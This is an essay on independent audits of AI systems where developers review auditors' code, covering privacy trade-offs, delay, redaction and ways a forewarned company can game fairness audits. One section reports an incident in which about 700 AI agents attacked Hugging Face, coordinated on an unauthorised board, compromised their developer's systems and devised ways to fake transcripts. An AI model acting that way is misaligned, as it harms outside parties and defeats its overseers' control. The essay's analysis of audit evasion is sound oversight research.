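One advantage of fixed rules over case-by-case review is that a developer that sets a rule before knowing the auditor's question cannot design the rule to block that question. The advantage disappears if the developer can change the rule after seeing the question. In *Syft Reviewer Allowlist*, changes to the list take effect within 30 seconds. To bind the developer, a contract or law would have to control changes to the rules, and perhaps specify the grounds on which the developer may object.

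Badly written rules can also leave the developer less safe than it thinks. OpenAI found this with Codex, its coding agent, which asks the user's permission before it runs certain commands. Some users got tired of the questions or did not understand the commands they were approving. A sizable minority of the users in OpenAI's internal traffic had told Codex to allow every command that began with "python", which covers practically any Python program. *Auto-approval* warns developers that a rule that checks only a file's name would similarly approve anything called main.py.

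The opposite problem arises when an auditor asks something the rule-writer did not foresee. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes software that checks statistical results using a fixed catalogue of tested procedures. If a researcher needs a method outside the catalogue, the software reports that it is not available. Under OpenMined's allowlist, an unfamiliar request instead stays in the queue until someone who works for the developer reviews it. Automatic approval therefore speeds up familiar questions, but the developer can still veto new ones, which are the most likely to uncover something it did not expect.

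Auditors can't avoid this by planning better. *ReLEAF* (2026), which proposes a system for sharing education data, notes that researchers find it hard to specify a purpose and an analysis plan before they have seen the data. In this system, the organisation holding the data knows who the researchers are but does not examine their plans closely before giving them access. Algorithms and a review of the outputs replace an application process that can take months.

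The US Census Bureau also puts much of its effort into checking outputs. According to *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025), researchers write their code on a synthetic dataset, the Bureau runs it on the confidential file, and the results go through a strict disclosure review.

An AI developer could similarly let any program from a known auditor run on one agreed asset, with no internet connection, a time limit and only a few rounded numbers as output. These limits apply equally to questions nobody foresaw, so the developer would need to read only the programs that need an exception. It would first have to remove keys and similar secrets from the machine, and add noise or minimum group sizes to protect individuals. The arrangement would work well for questions about user logs but less well for an audit of the model's internals, because the program needs access to the design details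 the developer wants to hide, and those details could be revealed in a few rounded numbers.

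## What audit code tells the developer about the auditor's suspicions

A developer that reads a program to check it for leaks also finds out what the auditor wants to know. Suppose a company sells a model that shortlists job applicants, and an auditor suspects that the model passes over older nurses. The auditor might submit this program to run on the company's log of past applications:

```python
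@sy.syft_function_single_use(data=application_log)
def audit(log):
    nurses = log[log["job"] == "nursing"]
    older = nurses[nurses["age"] >= 55]
    younger = nurses[nurses["age"] < 55]
    gap = younger["shortlisted"].mean() - older["shortlisted"].mean()
    return gap <= 0.05
```

The developer can now see that the auditor is interested in nursing jobs and in age, and divides applicants at 55. The metric is the difference between the two groups' shortlisting rates, and the model passes if younger applicants are ahead by no more than five percentage points. If the developer knows that the real gap is seven points, it knows that reducing the gap by two would be enough. It can also see that the program doesn't use the gender or ethnicity columns, so it has less to worry about there for now.

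The auditor learns much less, because the program returns only True or False. Limits on output protect the developer's secrets, but they also lead auditors to write narrow programs that reveal their question. A program that returned the shortlisting rate for every job and every age would hide the question among hundreds of others, but it would also release far more of the company's information.

When the audit tests a model instead of a log, the request may include the test prompts. A developer that has the prompts can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Trask and colleagues cite one study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test data, and another that found that such leaks inflate scores, especially for larger models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists protecting the integrity of test data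 as an unsolved technical problem.

Several requests together reveal the auditor's line of inquiry. If the auditor compares age groups across all jobs, then only in nursing, then only at one hospital group, the developer can infer that each answer gave the auditor a reason to continue. In OpenMined's 2023 tutorial, the developer sees each answer before the auditor does, so the developer could often guess the next request.

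### The mutual privacy problem in code review

Bucknall and colleagues define the mutual privacy problem using sets. The developer, M, knows a set of information, I_M, and wants to keep part of it, P_M, from the auditor. The auditor, E, knows I_E and wants to keep part of it, P_E, from the developer. R_E is the part of I_M that the auditor needs, and R_M is the part of I_E that the developer needs.

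There is a privacy problem if the auditor needs information that the developer wants to keep private (P_M ∩ R_E is not empty), or if the developer needs information that the auditor wants to keep private (P_E ∩ R_M is not empty). If both are true, the problem is mutual. "Information" here includes models, datasets, knowledge of what the other side is doing, and assurances, such as that the other side is keeping to the agreement.

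In the nursing audit, P_M contains the applicants' records. The auditor needs only a fact about those records, so running the code on the developer's server removes most of the conflict over P_M. P_E contains the auditor's suspicion and the pass mark. The developer needs assurance from the auditor that the program is safe to run. It doesn't need to know that the auditor is interested in older nurses, but if it can get that assurance only by reading the program, the whole program ends up in R_M.

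When the developer reviews audit code, it protects its own secrets but learns what the auditor suspects. Bucknall and colleagues make this criticism of OpenMined's 2023 proposal. The conflict would shrink if the developer could protect its secrets another way, for instance with software that limits what hidden code can do or through an intermediary that both sides trust.

### Counting what a request gives away

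Suppose the developer thinks the auditor could be investigating any of 20 subjects, all equally likely. The developer's uncertainty is log2(20), or about 4.3 bits, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it would need to ask to identify the subject. A request that identifies the subject removes all 4.3 bits, while one consistent with five subjects would leave log2(5), or about 2.3 bits.

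The auditor could hide the real request in a batch with decoys. If four requests arrive together and all look equally plausible, the developer is left with log2(4), or 2 bits, of uncertainty about which one is real. The table shows how review time and noise grow with the size of the batch, assuming that each review takes two hours and that the whole batch shares a privacy budget of ε = 1. The last column gives the average size of the noise that the standard method adds to a count when all the requests use the same people's records.

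| Requests in the batch | Uncertainty left | Review time | Typical error in a count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 bits | 2 hours | 1 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 4 hours | 2 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 8 hours | 4 |
| 20 | 4.3 bits | 40 hours | 20 |

Each extra bit of secrecy doubles the number of programs to review and run. Review time may grow more slowly, because programs that differ only in a column name are quick to read together, but computing grows in proportion. An audit that needs 10,000 responses from a model would need 40,000 with three decoys of the same size. The extra computing is a minor expense when the audit searches a log but a serious one when it runs a large model, and a developer that pays for it has a fair reason to object.

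The 2 bits of uncertainty also depend on the decoys being convincing. The developer knows its own weak points, and if it thinks one of the four requests has a 70% chance of being the real one and the others 10% each, only about 1.4 bits remain. If the auditor follows up with a second batch containing the same real subject and three new decoys picked at random from the other 19, there is a 58% chance that only the real subject appears in both batches. To avoid this, the auditor would have to keep following up the same decoys and paying for them.

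Even a perfect batch of four might not be enough, because a developer that can't tell which subject is real could prepare for all four. The decoys would still mean more work for the developer.

### What a forewarned developer could do

The developer's most direct response is to fix exactly what the auditor will test. The company in the example could raise the scores of nurses over 55 and leave those of older teachers and drivers unchanged. Some nurses would benefit, but the audit would then give a misleading picture of how the model treats older applicants in general. The developer needs time between review and execution to make such a change, perhaps hours to add a rule and longer to retrain a model.

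A developer could also tune the model to the metric. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the true positive rate, the share of real cases that a classifier catches. Suppose a toxicity filter catches 70 of the 100 toxic posts in a test set of 1,000. In minutes, the developer could lower the filter's cut-off until it blocks every post. The true positive rate would rise from 70% to 100%, but the filter would also block the 900 harmless posts. An auditor who measured only the true positive rate would see an improvement.

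Offering a different version of the model is faster still if the developer has one ready. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, but note that an AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows about every test and controls the system throughout. The developer can also switch models after the audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a scenario in which a platform shows the auditor a fair model, then changes to a more accurate but possibly unfair one. In this scenario, the new model must give the same answers as the old one to every question the auditor asked, but the platform can change its answers to any other question.

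These changes would not help much in the nursing audit, because it uses a log of past decisions, and a new model doesn't alter last year's shortlists. The developer would have to delete or edit records, which is quick but much harder to pass off as an honest improvement. In the tutorial's workflow, the developer could also deposit a false answer, which takes no preparation.

Finally, the developer could prepare a defense, such as by commissioning its own analysis of nursing applications or drafting a press statement. It can do this at any point before the auditor publishes, so running the code immediately after review would not prevent it. This is not necessarily bad, since an auditor's conclusion may be wrong and the developer is entitled to answer it.

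### Experiments on audits with known questions

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, measured how much an audited company could hide if it knew the auditor's questions. They simulated a platform that receives all the audit questions at once, recognises them as such, and changes its answers to the auditor while its users get the original model. They call this a worst case for the auditor.

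One set of models used US census data to predict whether people in Minnesota had a job, and the audit compared white people with everyone else. Another used photographs of celebrities to predict attributes such as whether they were smiling, and the audit compared men with women. In both cases the auditor measured the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of positive answers. To fake a small gap, the platform used four published methods for making models fairer, but applied them to the audit questions instead of the training data.

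The platform could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, and nearly all the methods could conceal the original unfairness completely. The auditor's defense was a private set of cases with known correct answers. If the platform's answers disagreed with too many of them, the auditor would flag it as dishonest. But honest models also make mistakes, on roughly 10% to 20% of cases in these experiments, so a careful platform can hide its changes among ordinary errors. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues increased the number of audit questions from 100 to 5,000, the unfairness the platform could hide without being flagged fell to zero in the smiling task, but the platform could still hide some in the other three settings they plotted.

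They also proved that the defense fails if the platform knows what the auditor regards as honest answers, because the platform can then choose answers that look both honest and fair. An auditor who puts the honesty check in the program submitted for review gives the developer this knowledge. The auditor could instead run the check privately on the returned answers, but would then need individual answers rather than a summary, and the developer may not want to release them.

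*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that if the auditor has only one interface, and the platform knows the questions and the metric, the auditor cannot detect any manipulation that meets the pass mark. The audit then shows only that the interface complies. A second source of answers, such as the product that ordinary customers use, would help the auditor detect manipulation.

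The amount of cheating required can be tiny. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, consider an audit of 400 yes-or-no decisions, 200 for each of two groups. Changing one answer moves that group's rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point. A company whose gap is one point above the limit can therefore pass by changing two answers. In general the number of changes is at least

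(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group.

Their remedy hides the cases the auditor checks among many others. The two sides agree on a large set of cases, and the company answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest that commits it to those answers. The auditor then picks some cases at random and fetches their answers by private information retrieval. For each answer it wants, the auditor encrypts the answer's position, and the company's computer combines the encrypted position with the whole table of answers. The auditor can decrypt that answer, and the company doesn't find out which one it was.

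Godinot and colleagues calculated what this would achieve on three real datasets if a company tried to hide half of its gap. The auditor knew the true answers to some cases, called check cases, from another source, and caught the company if it had changed its answer to any of them. If the company changes m of its n answers, the auditor has k check cases, and q is the probability that the company doesn't recognise a check case, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k. The table shows three of the seven comparisons, with 50 check cases.

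| Audit | Changes needed, questions known | Changes needed, questions hidden | Detection, known | Detection, hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffending predictions, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The large set was twice the size of the audit, yet the company had to change about four times as many answers. Because it didn't know which cases the auditor would pick, it needed a safety margin, which in these examples meant removing the whole gap instead of half. The likelihood of detection roughly doubled in most cases. In the reoffending audit with 20 check cases, it rose from 37% to 60%, which is a real gain. In the hate speech audit, the smaller group made up only 8% of the data and the gap was tiny, so the company would almost certainly have avoided detection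 either way.

Retrieval takes only between about a millisecond and four seconds per query, depending on the size of the table. The main burden is that the company has to answer twice as many questions. The company also still knows the metric and the full set of possible questions, so it can adjust its answers across the whole set.

All these studies concern models that choose between two answers. Changing yes-or-no decisions is much simpler than rewriting a chatbot's answers to open-ended questions so that they look natural. But a developer reviewing audit code would know the metric, the pass mark and often the exact questions, so it is realistic to assume that the audited company is well informed.

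### What companies are known to have done

The clearest documented case comes from Meta, whose public Ad Library lets anyone search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams. According to internal documents described in a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025), Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They wrote that they wanted such content to be "not findable" when regulators, journalists or investigators searched for it.

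A few months later, staff reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the requirement. Meta then built lists of keywords that regulators in other countries were likely to use.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone denied that this was misleading. He said that Meta removes the ads from its platforms as well as the library, and that fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams overall. Both accounts can be true, because deleting a scam ad protects people from it, but once Meta had cleaned up the results of the regulators' searches, they were no longer a fair sample of its advertising. This is the narrow patch from the nursing example, and it required months of advance knowledge.

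AI developers have also chosen which version of a model to present. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading lab tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and published the best scorer. The lab exploited the ranking's rules without having read any audit code. Leaked test questions are weaker evidence of intent, since they can enter training data by accident.

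In the published trials of code review, no developer is reported to have changed its model or data after reading a request. This is only mildly reassuring, because the developers had volunteered and an outside auditor would have had trouble noticing a change. The Meta case shows that a large company will act on what it knows about a regulator's questions when a lot of money is at stake. It is unknown whether an AI developer has done the same with an audit request.

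### The case for letting the developer look

Some audits would be better if the developer knew more about them. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes an early audit by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested whether models could, for example, copy themselves or resist being shut down. Anthropic accepts that auditors usually limit what they share to protect the integrity of a test. But after reading the final report, Anthropic's staff concluded that they could have helped the auditors find more concerning behavior if they had known more about the method. Getting a model to perform near its limits is hard, and most of the people who know how to do it work at AI companies.

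The same article describes several mistakes that an informed reader caught or could have caught. Some of Anthropic's models scored 0 on a test of social bias, which made them look unbiased. A colleague who had helped develop the test asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and they weren't. Anthropic also found bugs in the code of BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tests from outside contributors. HELM, a Stanford test suite, gave a misleading impression of Anthropic's Claude models because it didn't use the prompt format they had been trained on.

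Bucknall and colleagues reply that auditors could get many of these benefits if developers gave them more access and more information about the model. Auditors would sometimes have to rediscover what the developer already knew, but Bucknall and colleagues think independence may be worth the extra work.

The reply works well for the HELM problem, because a developer can document its prompt format without seeing a single test question. Finding bugs requires someone to read the code, but that could be another expert, or the developer once the result is final. The reply is weakest for the audit Anthropic described, because skill at drawing out a model's hidden abilities is hard to write down, and an auditor who lacks it may declare a dangerous model safe.

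This is also where the auditor depends most on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic was offering to help find problems in its own model, but a developer that wanted a clean report could read the same code and offer poor advice or none, and the auditor would have trouble noticing. An audit of shortlisting rates needs little of this expertise, so the auditor loses more by revealing the question than it gains from the developer's advice.

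A related objection is that secret audits escape public scrutiny, which could allow sloppy work. Bucknall and colleagues find this argument compelling. They suggest that an independent body could accredit auditors, or that openness could vary by subject, with more secrecy for tests that involve national security.

### How courts treat a lawyer's selection

American courts have disagreed for decades about whether a choice of evidence reveals the thinking behind it. In the Third Circuit's *Sporck v. Peil* (1985), shareholders had accused Charles Sporck, the president of National Semiconductor, of inflating the company's share price. The defendants handed over hundreds of thousands of documents. Before Sporck testified, his lawyers prepared him using a folder of documents they had selected, and the shareholders demanded to know which ones. The shareholders already had every document, so they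 would have learned only which ones the lawyers had chosen. The appeals court ruled that identifying the documents would reveal the lawyers' view of the case, and that the selection deserved the strong protection given to a lawyer's opinions.

According to McGuireWoods' *Court Applies a Key Sporck Doctrine Element* (2018), the Sporck doctrine applies only if both sides have the same access to the underlying documents. An audit request partly meets this condition. The developer already has the log, so it learns only about the auditor when it sees which columns the auditor chose. But the auditor doesn't have the log and needs the developer's permission to use it.

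Courts also disagree about the doctrine itself. FindLaw's *Are The Documents Of A Corporate Defendant Plaintiff's Work Product?* describes rulings that a grouping of documents does not reveal a lawyer's opinions in the protected sense. Casemine's *Affirmation of Judicial Case Management Authority Over Ordinary Work Product* explains one of them, from the litigation over a fire at the Dupont Plaza Hotel in San Juan. In 1988 the First Circuit upheld an order that made lawyers list their exhibits at least five days before questioning each witness. Submitting audit code for review gives the developer similar notice, but the developer may be able to use it to change the model, whereas a witness can rehearse answers but not change the exhibits.

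A recent case applies the doctrine to tests of an AI system. Writers who sued OpenAI for training ChatGPT on their books quoted some prompts in their complaint that had produced accurate summaries. Akin Gump, a law firm, reports that OpenAI asked for all the prompts and outputs, including those that did not support the writers' claims. A magistrate judge agreed, reasoning that OpenAI could not repeat the tests without the exact prompts and account settings (Washington Legal Foundation, 2025). In August 2024 a district judge overruled him, holding that the lawyers' prompts contained their "opinions about how to interrogate" the system (quoted in Inside Class Actions, 2026). McGuireWoods (2024) adds that the writers had given up protection for the prompts used in the complaint, but not for the rest. Mondaq reports that the same court later refused a similar request from Anthropic in another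 case because it was too broad.

These rulings protect lawyers in litigation, and an auditor working under a contract probably could not rely on them. But they suggest that an auditor could reveal its code once the result is final, instead of submitting it for review before the test. The authors' lawyers similarly tested first and then disclosed the prompts they relied on. The developer could still repeat the test and look for mistakes. The magistrate's concern would then be a reason to disclose every test, including those that found nothing, so that the auditor could not publish only the damaging ones.

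## How delay, narrowing and refusal limit an audit

A developer can avoid a bad audit result without changing its model. It can refuse to run the auditor's program, ask for a narrower question, delay its answer, or withdraw access.

Refusal is easier to notice than delay or narrowing. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review such models. The decision brought Anthropic bad press because outsiders could see that the test hadn't happened.

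Narrowing is harder to see. Suppose the auditor in the nursing example asks for shortlisting rates by age at each hospital group that uses the model. The developer cites its clients' confidentiality and agrees only to national figures. At one hospital group, which receives 2% of the applications, younger nurses are 50 percentage points ahead. Everywhere else they are 4 points ahead. If the mix of ages is the same at every employer, the national gap is

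0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 4 = 4.92 points,

and the model passes the auditor's five-point limit. The published audit would truthfully say that the auditor had tested for age bias.

A developer can take a long time to review code without giving a reason. In its entry on the UK government's website, OpenMined presents review "at their own pace" as a convenience for data owners, since nobody from the audit team has to be on site while the developer reads the code. The same freedom would let a reluctant developer wait until the audit ran out of time.

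A developer that withdraws access blocks even the requests that the auditor hasn't written yet, as happened to the plans for Twitter after Elon Musk bought it. The risk of losing access also affects audits that go ahead, because an auditor who will need access again next year has a reason not to upset the developer.

### What a slow review costs

Suppose an audit has a window of 15 working days, the auditor needs one day to write each request, and an approved program runs immediately. If the developer takes four days to review each request, a round lasts five days and the auditor gets three rounds. If the developer takes one day, a round lasts two days and the auditor gets seven. In general, the number of rounds is the window divided by the combined time for writing and review, rounded down.

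The loss is greatest when each question depends on the last answer. If the answers are yes or no, each extra round then doubles the number of situations the auditor can tell apart.

| Review time | Rounds in 15 days | Situations the auditor can tell apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 7 | 128 |
| 2 days | 5 | 32 |
| 4 days | 3 | 8 |
| 7 days | 1 | 2 |

In three rounds, the auditor might find an age gap in nursing and trace it first to one region and then to one hospital group. Four more rounds could show whether the gap remains among nurses with equal experience, whether it began with a particular version of the model, whether a filter or the model's own score causes it, and whether it also appears among teachers. An auditor who has to stop after three rounds knows where the gap is but not what causes it, so the developer can say that the older applicants were less qualified.

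Mistakes use up rounds too. In the Dailymotion and LinkedIn trials, code that had worked on mock data ran into problems on the real data. One such failure would take up a third of an audit with three rounds. A developer can also use up a round by waiting until the fourth day to ask for a clarification, if the review then starts again from the beginning.

The auditor can partly make up for the delay by sending several programs at once. If the first answer can only be yes or no, the auditor can write both follow-up questions in advance, along with the four that might come next. Seven programs in the first round and three in each of the next two would cover all seven steps in three rounds. But the developer would have to read 13 programs instead of 7, which might slow the review further, and would learn about suspicions the auditor never needed to pursue. The method also depends on foreseeing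 the possible answers. If each answer could take ten forms, planning three steps ahead would take 111 programs.

Real audit windows are often short. With a four-day review, auditors could complete four rounds in the 20 business days considered appropriate under the EU's code of practice, and one in the week that outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. The US government cut a planned 90-day mandatory review of models to a 30-day voluntary one, according to the technology news site TNW.

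A developer may have good reasons for a four-day review. Checking code for leaks takes time, and the people who can do it have other work. The auditor loses the same four rounds whether the developer is stalling or just busy, and usually can't tell which.

### Why auditors accept the terms

A developer can withdraw from a voluntary audit and continue to sell its model. For the auditor, almost any offer is therefore better than no audit, even three rounds when it wanted seven.

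The developer can also look for a different auditor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and that experts consider this a threat to independence. The White House accord doesn't remove this advantage, because a company that has promised to hire an auditor still doesn't need any particular one.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, has acknowledged that its dependence on good relationships with companies affected its report on an incident at OpenAI, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they write that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their findings. METR took no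 payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models, so the pressure came mainly from the need for future cooperation.

Auditors might do better by setting terms together. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about auditors who work inside AI companies. It asks that they keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and be open about the access they received. If most auditors insisted on these conditions, a developer couldn't easily get looser terms from another auditor. But the letter doesn't bind anyone, and an auditor who accepts less may get the work.

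### Six days at OpenAI

The published trials of code review give no approval times, so the better evidence comes from audits in which outsiders visited the company or asked it for material. In these audits, the developer decided what the auditors could study and for how long, though it didn't approve programs line by line.

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated on a message board they had set up without permission. Two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate.

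OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI also set the period to be studied, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the software hosting the board on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Those dates are sensible limits for a study of that attack, but they excluded activity that OpenAI itself had disclosed. Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

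The narrow date range weakened even the answers to permitted questions. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, when agents already had enough control that they could feasibly have deleted or edited messages. The investigators had no transcripts from the days after 13 July to check for this. They thought tampering was unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

The original plan gave the investigators two days. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out the limitations of this data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and they eventually reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI also let them use its models for analysis at ten times the original speed.

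The extra time changed the findings. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. It usually referred to one of the main organisers, which had handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. If the investigators had stopped after two days, they would not have found this mistake.

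Six days were still too few for the investigators to establish exactly how the agents planned to use one of their techniques for faking transcripts. The investigators also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, whose errors sometimes went unnoticed for a while. They couldn't question the main model involved, though OpenAI had a good reason. It had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and its own researchers couldn't use it either.

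OpenAI generously gave the investigators four extra days, which improved the report. But the investigators had no right to that time, and a less cooperative company could have ended the visit after two days.

### Who approves the published text

A developer can also use its veto on the report after the audit. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's account. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to 30 of these quotations, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

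Anthropic gave METR much more time for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 2026 and held about fifteen interviews.

METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore learn that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice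 as fast as before, and that much of the evidence for this is missing from the report.

These powers did not prevent criticism. The same agreement covered METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which METR could describe every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

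Other audits had similar rules. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a one-month assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger that AI agents might pose inside the companies. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could publish but had, in METR's words, "no editorial control". When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge what the public version left out.

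Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the companies' side. Some safety information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic's solution is to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

The terms remain in dispute. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of fear for their trade secrets. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. One proposal would have employees watch evaluators work, and another would bar evaluators from working inside two companies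 at once.

A company can make a conclusion unconvincing without changing it by removing the evidence. Another person with knowledge of such negotiations told Reuters that the details a company most wants to protect may also be the ones that show how dangerous a model is. When a code audit returns a single number, there is almost no difference between the evidence and the conclusion, so a company with the right to withhold the evidence can also withhold the finding.

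### How much access an audit needs

A narrower request does not always ruin an audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what auditors lose when a developer limits what they can see or how many questions they can ask. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model's internal workings each auditor could see, how much data it could collect, and how large it was.

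The auditors' first task was to estimate the difference between two groups' average predictions from a small classifier, a difference that can be at most 1. Seeing the model's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's network was reasonably large. A developer could therefore refuse such an auditor access to the internals with little effect on the estimate, but a tight limit on queries would make it much less accurate.

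The results were very different when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had swapped in the model's answer to a different question. Goyal and colleagues scored the detectors by how often they rated a randomly chosen fake answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5 however many questions they asked. Seeing the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, and seeing the internal layers together added roughly another 0.11.

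The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts but no access to internal layers scored 0.90 on average. Adding access to one layer raised the score to 0.98, and auditors with one layer and only 100 transcripts scored 0.92. Deeper layers added almost nothing. In this case, a developer could reasonably offer one layer instead of the whole model.

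But this worked only for the kinds of lies that the auditors had trained on. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds. An investigator looking for something unexpected would get a result closer to 0.67, so a developer shouldn't use the 0.99 to argue that it has already given enough access.

Goyal and colleagues leave for future work the length of an audit and the auditor's ability to choose each question after seeing the last answer. Nobody seems to have measured how much a slow review reduces what real auditors find. Comparing three rounds with seven shows how many questions an auditor loses, but not how many of those questions would have revealed anything.

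### Facebook, Instagram and the 2020 election

In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, invited academics to study how its platforms affected the US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team, which worked with the company's researchers. Stroud and Tucker had both been involved in Social Science One, an earlier attempt to open Facebook's data to academics.

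In one experiment, consenting users saw posts in reverse chronological order for three months instead of the algorithm's order. They spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Facebook had originally said no findings would be ready before mid-2021.

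The academics had better terms than most AI auditors. They took no pay from the company, registered their analysis plans in advance and had the final say over the papers. Meta could check drafts for privacy and legal problems but could not block results it disliked. Its staff handled the raw data, on the grounds that the company had to protect users' privacy.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, followed the project as an independent observer. In *Science* in 2023, he called the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he described the researchers' position as "independence by permission" and did not recommend the project as a model for others. Meta had influenced the agenda, and the researchers depended on its staff to tell them what data existed and how the systems worked. A company can narrow a study this way without rejecting any requests, because researchers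 can't ask for datasets they don't know about.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 that Facebook had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election, as part of emergency measures against misinformation. The change reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed, which the experiment used as its baseline, so the algorithm may have looked better in the study than it would have in a normal month.

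Code review for AI audits resembles this project in that outsiders design the analysis, insiders control the data, and the company decides whether there will be another study. Mock data helps with the problem Wagner described by showing auditors which columns exist, but only for the datasets the developer has chosen to load. The project is weaker evidence of how a company behaves under suspicion, because Facebook had proposed the study and the academics were asking about the company's effects on society, not whether it had broken a law or hidden a dangerous product. But the limits are more worrying because they appeared even in a project that both sides wanted.

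### The Justice Department's own inspector

An inspector general audits and investigates a US government department from within. A 1978 law gave inspectors general access to "all records" available to their departments, and for decades the Justice Department's inspector general received the records requested. In 2010, lawyers at the FBI, part of the department, began to object. They withheld grand jury testimony, wiretap material and consumer credit information, and they screened other records for such material before handing them over.

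The FBI's lawyers had a serious legal argument. Separate laws protect each of these kinds of information and limit who may receive them, and the lawyers did not think the general wording of the 1978 law overrode those protections. The attorney general or the deputy attorney general could still authorise access, and did so in the reviews where the dispute first arose.

Michael Horowitz, who became inspector general in 2012, objected to needing permission from the leaders of the department he was investigating, even when they granted it. He told Congress that the process was delaying his work. In February 2015, he reported that the FBI had missed deadlines for producing records in two investigations of alleged retaliation against whistleblowers. The FBI wanted to finish checking the records for protected material first.

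The department's Office of Legal Counsel mostly supported the FBI in July 2015. It concluded that the inspector general could receive the protected information for many reviews but not all. Congress settled the matter in December 2016 with the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which requires timely access despite any other law, unless that law expressly mentions inspectors general and limits their access.

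This case is most relevant to delay. Officials with a plausible reason for caution screened every request and held up investigations of their own organisation, even though they usually approved the requests in the end. Horowitz had far more bargaining power than an AI auditor, with a legal right to the records, a permanent office and the support of many members of Congress, yet he still needed years and a new law to end the screening.

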